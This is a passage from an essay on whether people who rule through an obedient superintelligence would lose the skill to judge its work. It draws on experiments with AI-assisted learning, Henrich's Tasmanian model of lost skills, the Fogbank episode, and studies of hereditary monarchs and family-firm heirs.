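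The researchers acknowledge this problem and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the other group 77. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the other group 7, a difference small enough to be chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76 per cent of the questions right against 89 for the other group, and skipped 8 per cent against 1. The effect is probably real, but the second experiment gives a better idea of its size for arithmetic than the first.

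How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as those who never had an assistant. Those who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89 per cent. These groups had done about equally well on the first test. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start.

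Part of the gap is presumably missed practice, since the people working alone had just done eleven problems and the copiers had not. The giving up matters more for commanders. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers lower people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. A commander who feels that way might never ask the superintelligence for the longer explanation.

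But the participants had little reason to persist. Their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, and there was no penalty for skipping, whereas a commander deciding about a delta has several million people to think of. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects could build up over months or years of use and become hard to reverse. That is a guess, because each experiment lasted about fifteen minutes and nobody knows whether the effect lasted even until that evening.

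### Learning to program without the errors

To study how people fail to gain a skill, researchers have to watch them try to learn it. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, and gave them two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All of them had up to 35 minutes and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

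The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent. They didn't finish significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which Shen and Tamkin plausibly attribute to the errors programmers met while working. The typical programmer without AI ran into three and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. This fits Bainbridge's claim that knowledge grows through use and feedback, since an error message is a form of feedback.

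Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing judgment. Shen and Tamkin wanted to know whether people would be able to supervise AI-written code. Their quiz tested whether people could tell what a piece of code does, what is wrong with it and which principles lie behind it. They left out questions that required writing code, so that syntax errors wouldn't distort the scores. On average, people who had handed the work to the AI were worse at judging code when tested an hour later.

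The average hides large differences. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
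| Asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The highest-scoring group let the AI do all the work and then asked it questions about that work. This is what one would want from a commander, but the group had only two people. Because the groups were so small and people chose their own methods, the results in the table are better treated as hypotheses. They do count against the idea that delegation alone harms skill, because everyone in the top and bottom rows had the AI write their code, but only those in the top row then tried to understand it.

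People may not make that effort. Several participants who had AI said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and some described themselves as lazy. In an early trial run, 35 per cent of the people Shen and Tamkin told not to use AI used it anyway. In the next run, after stricter warnings, about 25 per cent did. A governing body that made a rule about working some problems out by hand would have to deal with the same temptation.

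### Students who learned less, and students who learned more

Results from education are mixed. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The students solved more of the practice problems but scored 0.19 of a standard deviation lower than their classmates on an exam taken without it. The researchers also tested an AI tutor that gave hints written by teachers instead of solutions.

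*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises that study but reports the opposite result from its own experiment. In a supervised room at Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ordinary ChatGPT, with no special restrictions. All the students then took a test without it. Those who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays unaided.

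The students with AI studied no longer than the others, but they spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and looking things up, and they enjoyed it more. This may explain why the results differ. In the mathematics classes and the programming experiment, AI could do the exercises people were supposed to learn from. At Middlebury, it did some of the drafting, which left students more time to learn about gene editing, the subject of the test. Contractor and Reyes compared 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 of a standard deviation. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach.

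This is the best evidence for an optimistic view of the commanders. A minister today spends much of the week drafting, negotiating and following up with subordinates. Someone with a superintelligence to do that work could spend the time reading about silt and asking why deltas sink, and might end up knowing more than any minister does now.

One reason for caution is that the Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers, which gave them a motive to learn. Even so, Contractor and Reyes classed 32 per cent of the AI users as mostly having the AI do the work for them, and the improvement in those students' essays vanished once they had to write alone. The gains also tended to be larger among academically stronger students, so members of a governing body chosen for some other quality may gain less. And a multiple-choice test on what one has just read is easier than deciding who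 should lose their farmland.

### From programmers and pilots to commanders

These experiments all take the machine away and then test the person. This makes sense for pilots, because autopilots fail. But commanders keep their machine for good, so it doesn't matter whether they could subtract fractions or navigate by beacon without it. A fairer test would leave the machine on and measure whether people who had stopped doing the work themselves gave it worse orders or asked it worse questions. None of these studies did that. They exaggerate the danger in one respect, because commanders could do without much of the lost skill.

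They may understate it in another way, because the people they tested already had relevant experience. The programmers knew Python and had only to learn one more library, the pilots had once navigated real flights by beacon, and the students had spent more than a decade in schools that prepare people for work. A third-generation commander might have no experience of practical work to relate the machine's explanations to, and no experiment resembles that situation. The experiments found small effects, such as a lower quiz score after an hour. Predicting a governing class that can't tell a good plan from a bad one requires assuming that such effects accumulate over a lifetime. They might, but people might also adapt, as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have done by asking better questions.

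Commanders also still practise the skill at issue, which is judging. They don't build dikes, but they judge orders every day. Arthur's figure of 1.40 describes people who didn't practise for a year, and a commander may approve a thousand plans in that time. This is probably the strongest objection to applying the decay figures to commanders at all.

If Bainbridge is right that people improve by finding out whether they were wrong, commanders' competence depends on feedback, which a governing body often won't get. Most commanders who approve inadequate dikes will retire before a flood reveals the mistake, and when a plan goes well, they can't easily tell whether their order was good or the superintelligence carried out a mediocre one skillfully. A thousand approvals without correction could make them more confident without improving their judgment. Where results arrive within a year or two,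 as with a change to a school timetable, practice in judging should work as it does anywhere else. Commanders' competence should therefore hold up reasonably well on small decisions with quick results and be weakest on large ones with slow results, though none of these experiments tests this.

If the early typists are any guide, a founding commander who was once a finance minister and is now out of practice could regain much of the old skill with a few months' effort. A successor who never had the skill would need either the original work to learn from or a good substitute for it.

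## How knowledge is lost between generations

Commanders who never did the work must learn about it from people who did, and later teach their own successors. Losses too small to notice in one handover can become large over several. If each generation passes on nine-tenths of what it knew, about 35 per cent (0.9^10) is left after ten handovers.

The losses multiply like this only when each generation learns from the one before, as Forster's lecturers wanted to learn about the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators. People who can consult an original start where their great-grandparents did. A student today can read Euclid's proofs rather than depend on a teacher's memory of them. Writing therefore protects knowledge well if someone can write it down and someone later reads it.

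### Henrich's model

The best-known mathematical treatment of such losses, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, concerns skills passed on without writing. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) tries to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania had so few kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years earlier. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland 200 kilometres away had nearly all of those and hundreds more. The Tasmanians had also stopped making some tools that their ancestors made. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago, though the stone tools improved slightly over time.

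Henrich's explanation is that too few people were learning from one another. Suppose every learner tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Complicated skills are hard to copy, so learners typically end up worse than their model by some amount, α. But their results vary, and β measures how widely. Through luck or experiment, a few learners may surpass the person they copied, and the next generation will copy the best of them. The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. If N people learn the skill, its average level changes each generation by

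−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape Henrich chose for the spread of results, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail.

The skill improves when the total is positive and decays when it is negative. The break-even point is N = e^(α/β − 0.577), so a skill for which α is seven times β holds only if more than about 616 people practise it. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had around 800 learners for a given skill, starting from a population of 4,000 and leaving out children, people too old to take up new methods, and whichever sex didn't do the task. With 800 learners, a skill survives if α/β is below about 7.3. Easier skills can keep improving while harder ones disappear, which would explain the stone tools.

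A governing body is much smaller than Tasmania. If nobody outside it practises the skill, and the ratio is again seven, the formula gives:

| People who practise the skill | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 12 | −3.9β |
| 50 | −2.5β |
| 616 | 0 |
| 4,000 | +1.9β |

The figure for twelve people is only illustrative, because the ratio of seven behind it is an example. A decline of 3.9β is about three standard deviations of the learners' results on Henrich's curve, which is implausibly fast for a body that makes any effort to educate its successors. Henrich hoped that experiments would eventually supply real values for tools and crafts, but judgment about public finance would be much harder to measure than the straightness of an arrow.

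The formula's shape is more useful than its numbers. The formula uses the logarithm of N, so doubling the body from 12 members to 24 gains only 0.7β, while halving α cuts the number of people needed from 616 to 19. A small governing body that wants to keep a difficult skill should therefore work on its teaching before adding members.

Having more people also helps only when learners can tell who is best. A young hunter can see whose spear hits the animal, but a young commander can't easily see whose orders were good when a superintelligence has made everybody's plans run smoothly. The commander may end up copying whoever sounds most confident. If learners choose whom to copy at random, a larger body does no better than a small one, because the effect is the same as setting N to 1. The loss at a ratio of seven is then 6.4β per generation.

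### Objections to the model

Several archaeologists think Henrich is wrong about Tasmania. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only artefact the islanders definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. People who had given up bone points still wove baskets, built bark canoes and mined ochre, all of which are harder. If a shortage of learners destroys difficult skills first, the islanders should have lost those skills before they lost bone points.

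Henrich has a longer list of probable losses, including warm clothing and fishing, but he grants that the Tasmanians may never have had some of these skills. Fish bones vanish from the record about 3,800 years ago, for example, and one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. (Seal bones carry on after the fish bones stop, which Henrich thinks is awkward for this theory.)

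The Tasmanians may instead have given up skills because they no longer needed them. Read (2006) argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* that their tools were good enough for their tasks, and that a change in how they got food explains the losses better than a lack of experts to imitate. Henrich had already answered earlier explanations of this kind by pointing out that people in Tierra del Fuego, where the climate was similar but harsher, used bows, fishing nets and sewn clothing. If Read is right, though, it can be sensible to drop a skill that is no longer needed, and much of what commanders forgot might be no loss either.

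The theoretical dispute is mostly about whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues cite evidence that people in small societies learn largely from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or the majority, population size stops mattering. They add that a group whose skills are slipping can practise more. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) that population size also matters much less when a complex skill is defined differently.

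In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) point out that learners don't have to copy the best person every time. If they do so only occasionally, skills grow or decay more slowly, but the number of people needed to maintain them stays the same. Vaesen, one of the critics, had earlier tested more cautious assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and found that Henrich's model largely held. Henrich and colleagues deferred their answer on the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper.

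Tests outside Tasmania give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, such as a risky environment, and six found no effect of population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports an effect among 40 farming and herding peoples, though Mark Collard later co-wrote the critique with Vaesen. Henrich and colleagues object that a census is the wrong measure because the relevant number is how many people exchange information, which often includes people in neighbouring groups.

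Experimenters also disagree about whether larger groups build up more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which larger or better-connected groups did. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' work. Planes flew further over the generations when each person saw one predecessor's work, but didn't improve when each person saw the work of two or four. The extra examples may have been too much to keep in mind.

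The role of N is therefore doubtful. But these critics don't deny that people copy complicated skills imperfectly, and that part of the model matters more for a small governing body.

### Knowledge that never reaches the page

Nuclear weapons design is a modern example of a difficult craft practiced by very few people. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research. That is far fewer people than in Henrich's Tasmanian examples, yet the craft had lasted half a century. The designers did this work for a living, and they could test their judgment with explosions.

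Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. In the version of the study printed in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they contrast explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store, with tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. Barring a catastrophe, explicit knowledge is safe once enough copies exist, but tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it die, unless they have trained someone. Anyone who wants it back has to reinvent it, because no complete set of instructions exists. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nobody designed a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb.

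Their historical evidence begins with the first designers, who badly underestimated the job. The basic idea of an atomic bomb was in place by early 1943. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought the theoretical problems would need three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones. The laboratory's technical staff grew to around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be trivial.

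Copying the atomic bomb took about as long as inventing it. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on it. These delays are an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and a sketch of the bomb would have helped little with that.

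By the 1990s, nuclear weapons designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgment. They may have been right, but they also had a reason to say so, because their jobs depended on their judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a nation starting again would know a bomb was possible, could borrow know-how from civilian nuclear power, and might build a crude one by a simpler route.

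The American government has since had to relearn how to make "Fogbank", the code name for a secret material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles. In 2000 it decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish the warheads, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a Los Alamos journal. Most of the people who had made the material were no longer available, so staff reconstructed the process from historical records. Federal auditors quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* said this was difficult because the agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left.

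*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says the trouble cost $69 million and caused a delay of at least a year. It also complicates the story of a forgotten recipe, because the agency knew beforehand that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities. The agency planned to build a new plant early and rehearse the process in an existing pilot plant, but the new plant opened about a year late and the agency didn't use the pilot plant as planned. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames terrible management and denies that technical expertise was lacking. Poor management did turn the risk into delay and expense, but the denial is hard to reconcile with the GAO's report, which shows that the risk came from lost knowledge.

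Better filing would have prevented the part of the difficulty that came from poor records. According to a popular account by Historic Mysteries, modern cleaning methods were also removing an impurity that the material needed, and the original makers hadn't known that it mattered. This is a weak source for a secret process, but Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which comments on the Los Alamos journal's article, also identifies the impurity as the key. If the account is correct, even conscientious makers could not have recorded the crucial step. Their successors then learned to control the material better than the original makers had.

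Experts recovered this knowledge in under a decade and improved on it. They had a definite material to reproduce, they could tell when they had failed, and they badly wanted to succeed. Other recipes may be in a similar state. A later audit, described in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts*, found that the agency had documented some processes badly and rarely practised others. Practising them deliberately would preserve the knowledge, but it would cost money.

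The same loss can happen in ordinary office work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that withdrew an automated accounting system and found that its staff could no longer do the work. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites the study to support a broader claim that organisations often assume ability will return once a system is gone, although they may lack skilled staff and tacit knowledge, and their people may trust their own judgment less. A single firm can't show how common this is. But the firm discovered the loss only by removing the system, and a governing body with a permanent machine would never get that chance.

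### A teacher that forgets nothing

Knowledge was lost when Tasmania's bone workers died and when the makers of Fogbank retired. An obedient superintelligence would not die or retire, and it would keep everything that people had written down. It could also teach tacit knowledge as people do, by setting exercises, watching the learner and correcting mistakes, with endless patience and a very good simulator. Many of the trillion person-years of learning that Russell worries about losing would remain available to anyone who asked.

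In Henrich's formula, α could then be close to zero for anyone who wants to learn, if learners are measured against the best human predecessor rather than the machine. If α were zero, one learner per generation would be enough to keep a skill from declining.

Commanders would no longer depend on one another for their knowledge, because each generation could learn from the same superintelligence. If one commander never grasped why deltas sink, the next could still learn it properly, so the loss would last one career and would not compound. This answers the simplest version of the worry, in which knowledge disappears when the last person who had it dies.

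An obedient superintelligence teaches what its commanders ask it to teach, and they may not ask for the lessons they need, because their upbringing shapes what they think is important. Suppose each generation drops the dullest tenth of the subjects the previous one studied. The tenth generation after the founders would know roughly 35 per cent of the original subjects, however good the teaching. Commanders might also add subjects, perhaps more than they drop, but they would probably choose interesting ones such as astronomy over dull ones such as soil mechanics.

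Henrich describes a possible case of a lost desire in Tasmania. The islanders were astonished at how many fish the Europeans caught, and disgusted at the thought of eating them. They repeatedly refused gifts of fish while accepting other things. Eating a fish that someone else has caught takes no skill, so a loss of skill doesn't explain the refusals. If their ancestors had fished, as most Australian archaeologists believe, the islanders had lost the desire for fish as well as the means of catching them, and few would have wanted a visitor to teach them net-making. However, disliking a food is very different from being indifferent to public finance.

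People also have trouble asking for knowledge that they don't know they lack. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls a broader loss of this sort "capacity dissolution", in which good work keeps arriving but the people who rely on it can no longer explain, challenge or correct it. Yao assumes a "perfect AI" that carries out any task flawlessly once someone has specified the goal but has no authority to choose goals, which is close to an obedient superintelligence.

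Yao distinguishes this from deskilling. A doctor who no longer calculates risk scores by hand may do the job just as well, but losing the ability to tell that a score is implausible for the patient in the room is more serious. Yao lists five capacities that people need however good the machine is: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising an arrangement, and taking part in the shared work through which people learn to do the other four. A society can lose these capacities even while its specialists keep every technical skill, and a superintelligence would itself be the specialist.

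The loss is hard to see because the output often improves while it happens. The loss also compounds, because each successful delegation can remove another chance to learn how to govern delegation. In the delta, the first commanders might spend months arguing with farmers over whose land to flood. Their successors might have the machine set out both sides of the argument, and the third generation might read a one-page summary with a recommendation. Each document would be clearer than the last, but the third generation would never have had to defend a choice to someone who would lose a farm because of it.

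Yao presents this as a conceptual argument and measures nothing, so it doesn't show how fast or how far such a loss would go. The argument also leaves room for a remedy that the Tasmanians didn't have. Every ten years, the commanders could ask the superintelligence what their predecessors could judge that they cannot. It would answer truthfully and offer to teach them, so the loss would be reversible as long as somebody asked.

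Asking the superintelligence which skills they had lost might not be enough, because the commanders would also have to care about the answer. They might care no more than a city dweller today cares about being unable to shoe a horse. For many of the lost skills, they would be right not to care. The superintelligence could tell them which of the others still mattered for judging orders, but learning those might take years of work that nothing forced them to do.

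## Hereditary rulers: ability, upbringing and results

For centuries, the crown in Europe's monarchies usually passed to the late ruler's eldest son, regardless of his ability. A governing body commanding an obedient superintelligence might choose successors in much the same way if its members preferred their own children or people like themselves. The records of monarchs, and of heirs to family companies, give some idea of the results.

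### Inbreeding as a lottery

Carlos II became king of Spain in 1665 at four, when he was only starting to talk, and he didn't walk until he was eight. After his mother's regency ended, he could not govern, or even choose ministers and keep them in office, and Spain declined. Carlos III, who inherited the throne in 1759, chose capable ministers, and Spain did well.

It is hard to show that able kings make states successful. Historians may call a king able because his state did well, and a well-ordered state may bring up better kings. In *History's Masters*, the economists Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) tried to address these problems using 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800.

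Ottinger and Voigtländer took their ratings of rulers from Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer who graded Europe's royal families from reference books and national histories in the early twentieth century. Woods judged 123 of the rulers clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 neither. He also graded how each state fared during the reign, based on factors such as its finances, army, trade, law and order, and the condition of its people. Ottinger and Voigtländer added changes in each state's territory and urban population, two measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

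In a simple comparison of rulers of the same state, one standard deviation more ability was associated with 0.62 of a standard deviation better performance and 11 per cent more territory. (A standard deviation of ability is slightly less than the gap between a middling ruler and a capable one on Woods's scale.) However, successful kings may have been flattered with high ability ratings. To rule that out, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that made some rulers less able than others for reasons unconnected with the condition of the country.

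The study used inbreeding as its source of differences in rulers' ability. Royal families married their relatives for generations, and children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability, in per cent, that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of siblings. Carlos II's parents were uncle and niece, but his coefficient was 25.36 because their ancestors had also married one another. Carlos III's was 3.9. Nobody at the time knew that inbreeding was harmful, and some thought it kept the royal blood pure, so the ability of each state's ruler was approximately random.

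One standard deviation more inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability by 0.31 of a standard deviation and the state's performance by 0.25 of a standard deviation. If inbreeding damaged states only by making their rulers less able, then one standard deviation more ability raised performance by 0.25 / 0.31, or about 0.8 of a standard deviation. The same calculation gives 16 per cent more territory and 14 per cent more people in towns. These estimates use only 238 of the reigns, because the genealogies are missing or incomplete for the others, and they exclude Turkey.

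These effects are large. Ottinger and Voigtländer calculate that if Spain's rulers between 1500 and 1790 had been only as inbred as Prussia's, Spain's territory in Europe would have grown by 58 per cent over twelve reigns instead of shrinking by 7 per cent. This result is hard to take literally, since Spain's neighbours would have fought back, but it shows how modest differences add up over successive reigns.

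### How far to trust the estimate

The third step assumes that inbreeding affected states only through rulers' ability. Inbreeding might also have damaged states by making rulers sickly or unstable, or royal families might have married cousins when the country was already in trouble. Ottinger and Voigtländer tested both possibilities. They found no sign that height, strength, lifespan or number of children accounted for the results, and in a rough breakdown, intellect accounted for about three-quarters of the effect and temperament for much less. To test the second possibility, they excluded inbreeding that came from the parents' own close relationship and used only what had built up in earlier generations, which a king choosing a bride could not have worked out. The estimate for state performance hardly changed (0.82), but it is less certain because this hidden inbreeding predicts ability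 less well.

Woods's ratings are a more obvious weakness. He was a eugenicist who expected marriages within successful dynasties to produce superior rulers. That prejudice should have led him to overrate inbred rulers, which would bias the results against the finding, but it is still a reason to doubt his judgment. For Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters*, an assistant used encyclopedias to rate 171 of the same rulers without consulting Woods. The two agreed exactly on 98 rulers and reached opposite verdicts on 20. When the researchers used their own ratings of both rulers and states, the simple association fell from 0.62 to 0.46.

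The exact figure of 0.8 is therefore unreliable. The link between inbreeding and territory is more reliable because it doesn't depend on Woods's ratings of kings. An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's inbreeding reduced the state's territory by about 5 per cent per reign.

More land is not necessarily a good result. Able rulers gained townspeople mostly by acquiring towns, and towns already within their borders grew no faster than usual. However, the researchers also found that able rulers improved law and order, public finances and living conditions. In six states with yearly estimates of national income, one standard deviation more ability raised growth in income per person by about 0.2 per cent a year, roughly the average growth rate of the period. The researchers acknowledge that those income figures are shaky.

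For the commanders of a superintelligence, the main limitation is that this lottery distributed inborn ability, so it doesn't show what happens to people of normal intelligence who have never had to work. Inbred and less inbred kings alike grew up at court expecting to rule, and many had excellent teachers. Louis XIV of France hired the bishop Bossuet, one of the best writers in the country, who wrote a history of the world for the heir's lessons. By most accounts the boy learned little from it, and he died before he could become king. The harm from inbreeding also came mainly from the most inbred 30 per cent of rulers, and a governing body could avoid that part of the problem by not recruiting people whose parents are cousins.

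Even the two Carloses, whose comparison best illustrates the effect of ability, differed in experience as well as genes. Carlos III had ruled Naples for about 25 years before he inherited Spain, so he arrived with more practice than almost any other new king in Europe. Comparing the two would therefore illustrate the effect of experience just as well.

### What parliaments changed

Rulers' ability made a measurable difference only where institutions did not substantially limit their power. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored these limits in the years just before each reign, so the ruler's own conduct couldn't affect the score. Among rulers without substantial limits, one standard deviation more ability brought 14 per cent more territory and 16 per cent more people in towns. Among those who faced substantial limits, the estimated effect was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable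 from zero.

England shows the same change within one country. Before 1600, its fortunes followed its monarchs' ability about as closely as those of France or Spain followed theirs. After 1600, as Parliament gained power over the crown, the connection disappeared.

This finding rests on much less evidence than the main one, since only about one reign in twenty counts as constrained. Inbreeding is also a weak instrument for separating the effect of ability in constrained reigns from its effect in the rest. A second test gives the finding some support. It classed a state as constrained if its parliament met more than once every two years, on average, over a century. Far more reigns fit this definition, and ability again made no difference in them.

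### Princes who governed and princes who stayed indoors

The Ottoman Empire, which the inbreeding estimates omit, comes closer to an experiment in upbringing. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, sultans sent their teenage sons to govern provinces, each with a tutor and a small court. A prince spent years dealing with taxes, soldiers and petitioners before he had any chance of the throne. When the sultan died, his sons often fought for the succession, and the winner had his brothers killed. Mehmed III, who took the throne in 1595 and had nineteen brothers strangled, was the last sultan who had governed a province.

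In the seventeenth century the Ottoman dynasty began keeping its princes inside the palace, in quarters later known as the *kafes*, or cage. The throne usually went to the oldest male of the family, who might have waited there for decades. Süleyman II had spent about forty years in confinement when officials came to put him on the throne in 1687, and he reportedly thought they had come to kill him.

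The cage, the confinement of Ottoman princes in the palace, meant that men who had governed nothing and met hardly anyone took charge of an empire. Older histories understandably made it a leading cause of Ottoman decline. It would be the best historical case of rulers who never learned to govern, but other things changed too, so the effect of the confinement is hard to isolate.

But much else changed too. The empire was fighting the Habsburgs and the Persians, prices were rising, and rebels controlled much of Anatolia. The old system had also selected princes, because the one who reached the throne had usually outmanoeuvred several rivals with armies. The empire lost the training and the brutal selection at about the same time, and no one can say which loss mattered more. Individual sultans don't fit the pattern neatly either. Selim II governed provinces for years and then left most of the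 work to his grand vizier. Murad IV became sultan at eleven, never governed a province, and recaptured Baghdad in 1638.

Many historians now reject the idea of a long Ottoman decline. Baki Tezcan argues in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010) that power spread from the dynasty to a wider political class, including the janissaries (the sultan's standing infantry), who could depose a sultan they disliked. On this view, sultans became weaker partly because others had learned to restrain them, much as happened to English kings.

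The empire also found a substitute for a competent sultan. In 1656 Mehmed IV, who had come to the throne at six, made an elderly official named Köprülü Mehmed grand vizier and gave him sweeping powers. Köprülü and his son ran the government for the next twenty years, restored order and completed the conquest of Crete. Then the office passed to Kara Mustafa, a member of the same household, who besieged Vienna in 1683 and led the army into a disastrous defeat. A ruler who leaves everything to an excellent minister does well until a worse one takes over. An obedient superintelligence would at least remove that risk.

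### Heirs to companies

Family companies provide much better data than empires, because there are thousands of them and they publish accounts. *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2006) compared 335 changes of chief executive at American public companies. In 122 cases the new chief was a relative of the old one, of the founder or of a large shareholder. Within three years, operating profits relative to assets were 14 per cent lower at these companies than at those that promoted someone unrelated.

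The shortfall came from firms whose heirs had not attended a selective college. Their profits were about 25 per cent lower, while firms whose heirs had attended one showed no significant shortfall. Pérez-González treats the college mainly as a sign of ability, and suspects that the other heirs got the job because of their surname. The education itself may also have helped, and these figures can't separate its effect from that of ability.

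Families choose when to appoint a relative, so the companies that do may differ from the rest in other ways. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, got around this by using another chance event, the sex of the departing chief's first child. Among 5,334 successions in Denmark, a relative took over in 29.4 per cent of cases when the first child was a girl and 39 per cent when it was a boy. Companies in the two groups were alike in size, age and profitability, so any later difference presumably came from the extra family successions.

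Companies whose departing chief had a firstborn son lost around one percentage point of return on assets compared with those whose chief had a firstborn daughter. Since the child's sex changed whether a relative took over in only about one company in ten, the loss in those companies must have been several times larger. Bennedsen and colleagues put it at four percentage points or more, when the average return in the whole sample was 6.5 per cent. The loss was largest in fast-growing industries and in those with highly educated workers. The researchers found no clear loss in industries where family succession was common, perhaps because running such a company depends less on rare skill.

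These studies compare heirs with professionals who had to compete for the job, so they show the value of having a choice of candidates, but not whether heirs did badly because of who they were or how they grew up. *Underperformance in Family Successions* (Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson, 2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of upbringing by comparing heirs with one another. It divides the heirs to Norwegian companies into insiders, who had been in the company or on its board for at least three years before taking over, and outsiders, who came from elsewhere.

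| New chief executive | Change in return on assets after taking over |
|---|---|
| Heir from inside the company | −0.4 points (no clear change) |
| Heir from outside the company | +2.1 points |
| Unrelated professional | +1.3 points |

The outsiders did at least as well as the professionals, so the whole disadvantage of family succession came from the insiders. The gap between insiders and outsiders remained when Kustec and colleagues compared only firstborn sons, who come from an equally small pool in both groups. It shrank when they took account of how many other employers an heir had worked for. They suggest that insiders absorb their parents' beliefs about how to run the business, while outsiders have seen other ways to run one.

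There are other possible explanations. The most talented children may get the best outside offers, in which case outside work reveals ability rather than creating it. Companies that insiders took over had already been outperforming their competitors, and those that outsiders took over had been underperforming, so both groups may partly have been moving back towards the average.

The sons among the insiders had typically worked in the family company for nearly ten years, though close to half had never held a full-time job anywhere else. If the explanation about absorbed beliefs is right, having work to do is not enough to make a good successor, and it also matters whether the successor has seen the work done differently. That experience would be hard to arrange under a permanent governing body, because there would be no equivalent outside organization to send the children to.

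### Where heirs did better

*The Logic of Hereditary Rule* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2017), however, found that economies sometimes grew faster under hereditary leaders. It used data on 2,097 national leaders between 1874 and 2004 and counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. Where institutions placed only weak limits on the leader, the economy grew about one percentage point a year faster under hereditary leaders than under others. Where the limits were strong, there was no difference.

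This happened even though the heirs were less likely to have a degree. They took office at 42 on average instead of 53, and stayed for eleven and a half years instead of five. If a ruler's ignorance were ruinous by itself, one would expect the opposite result.

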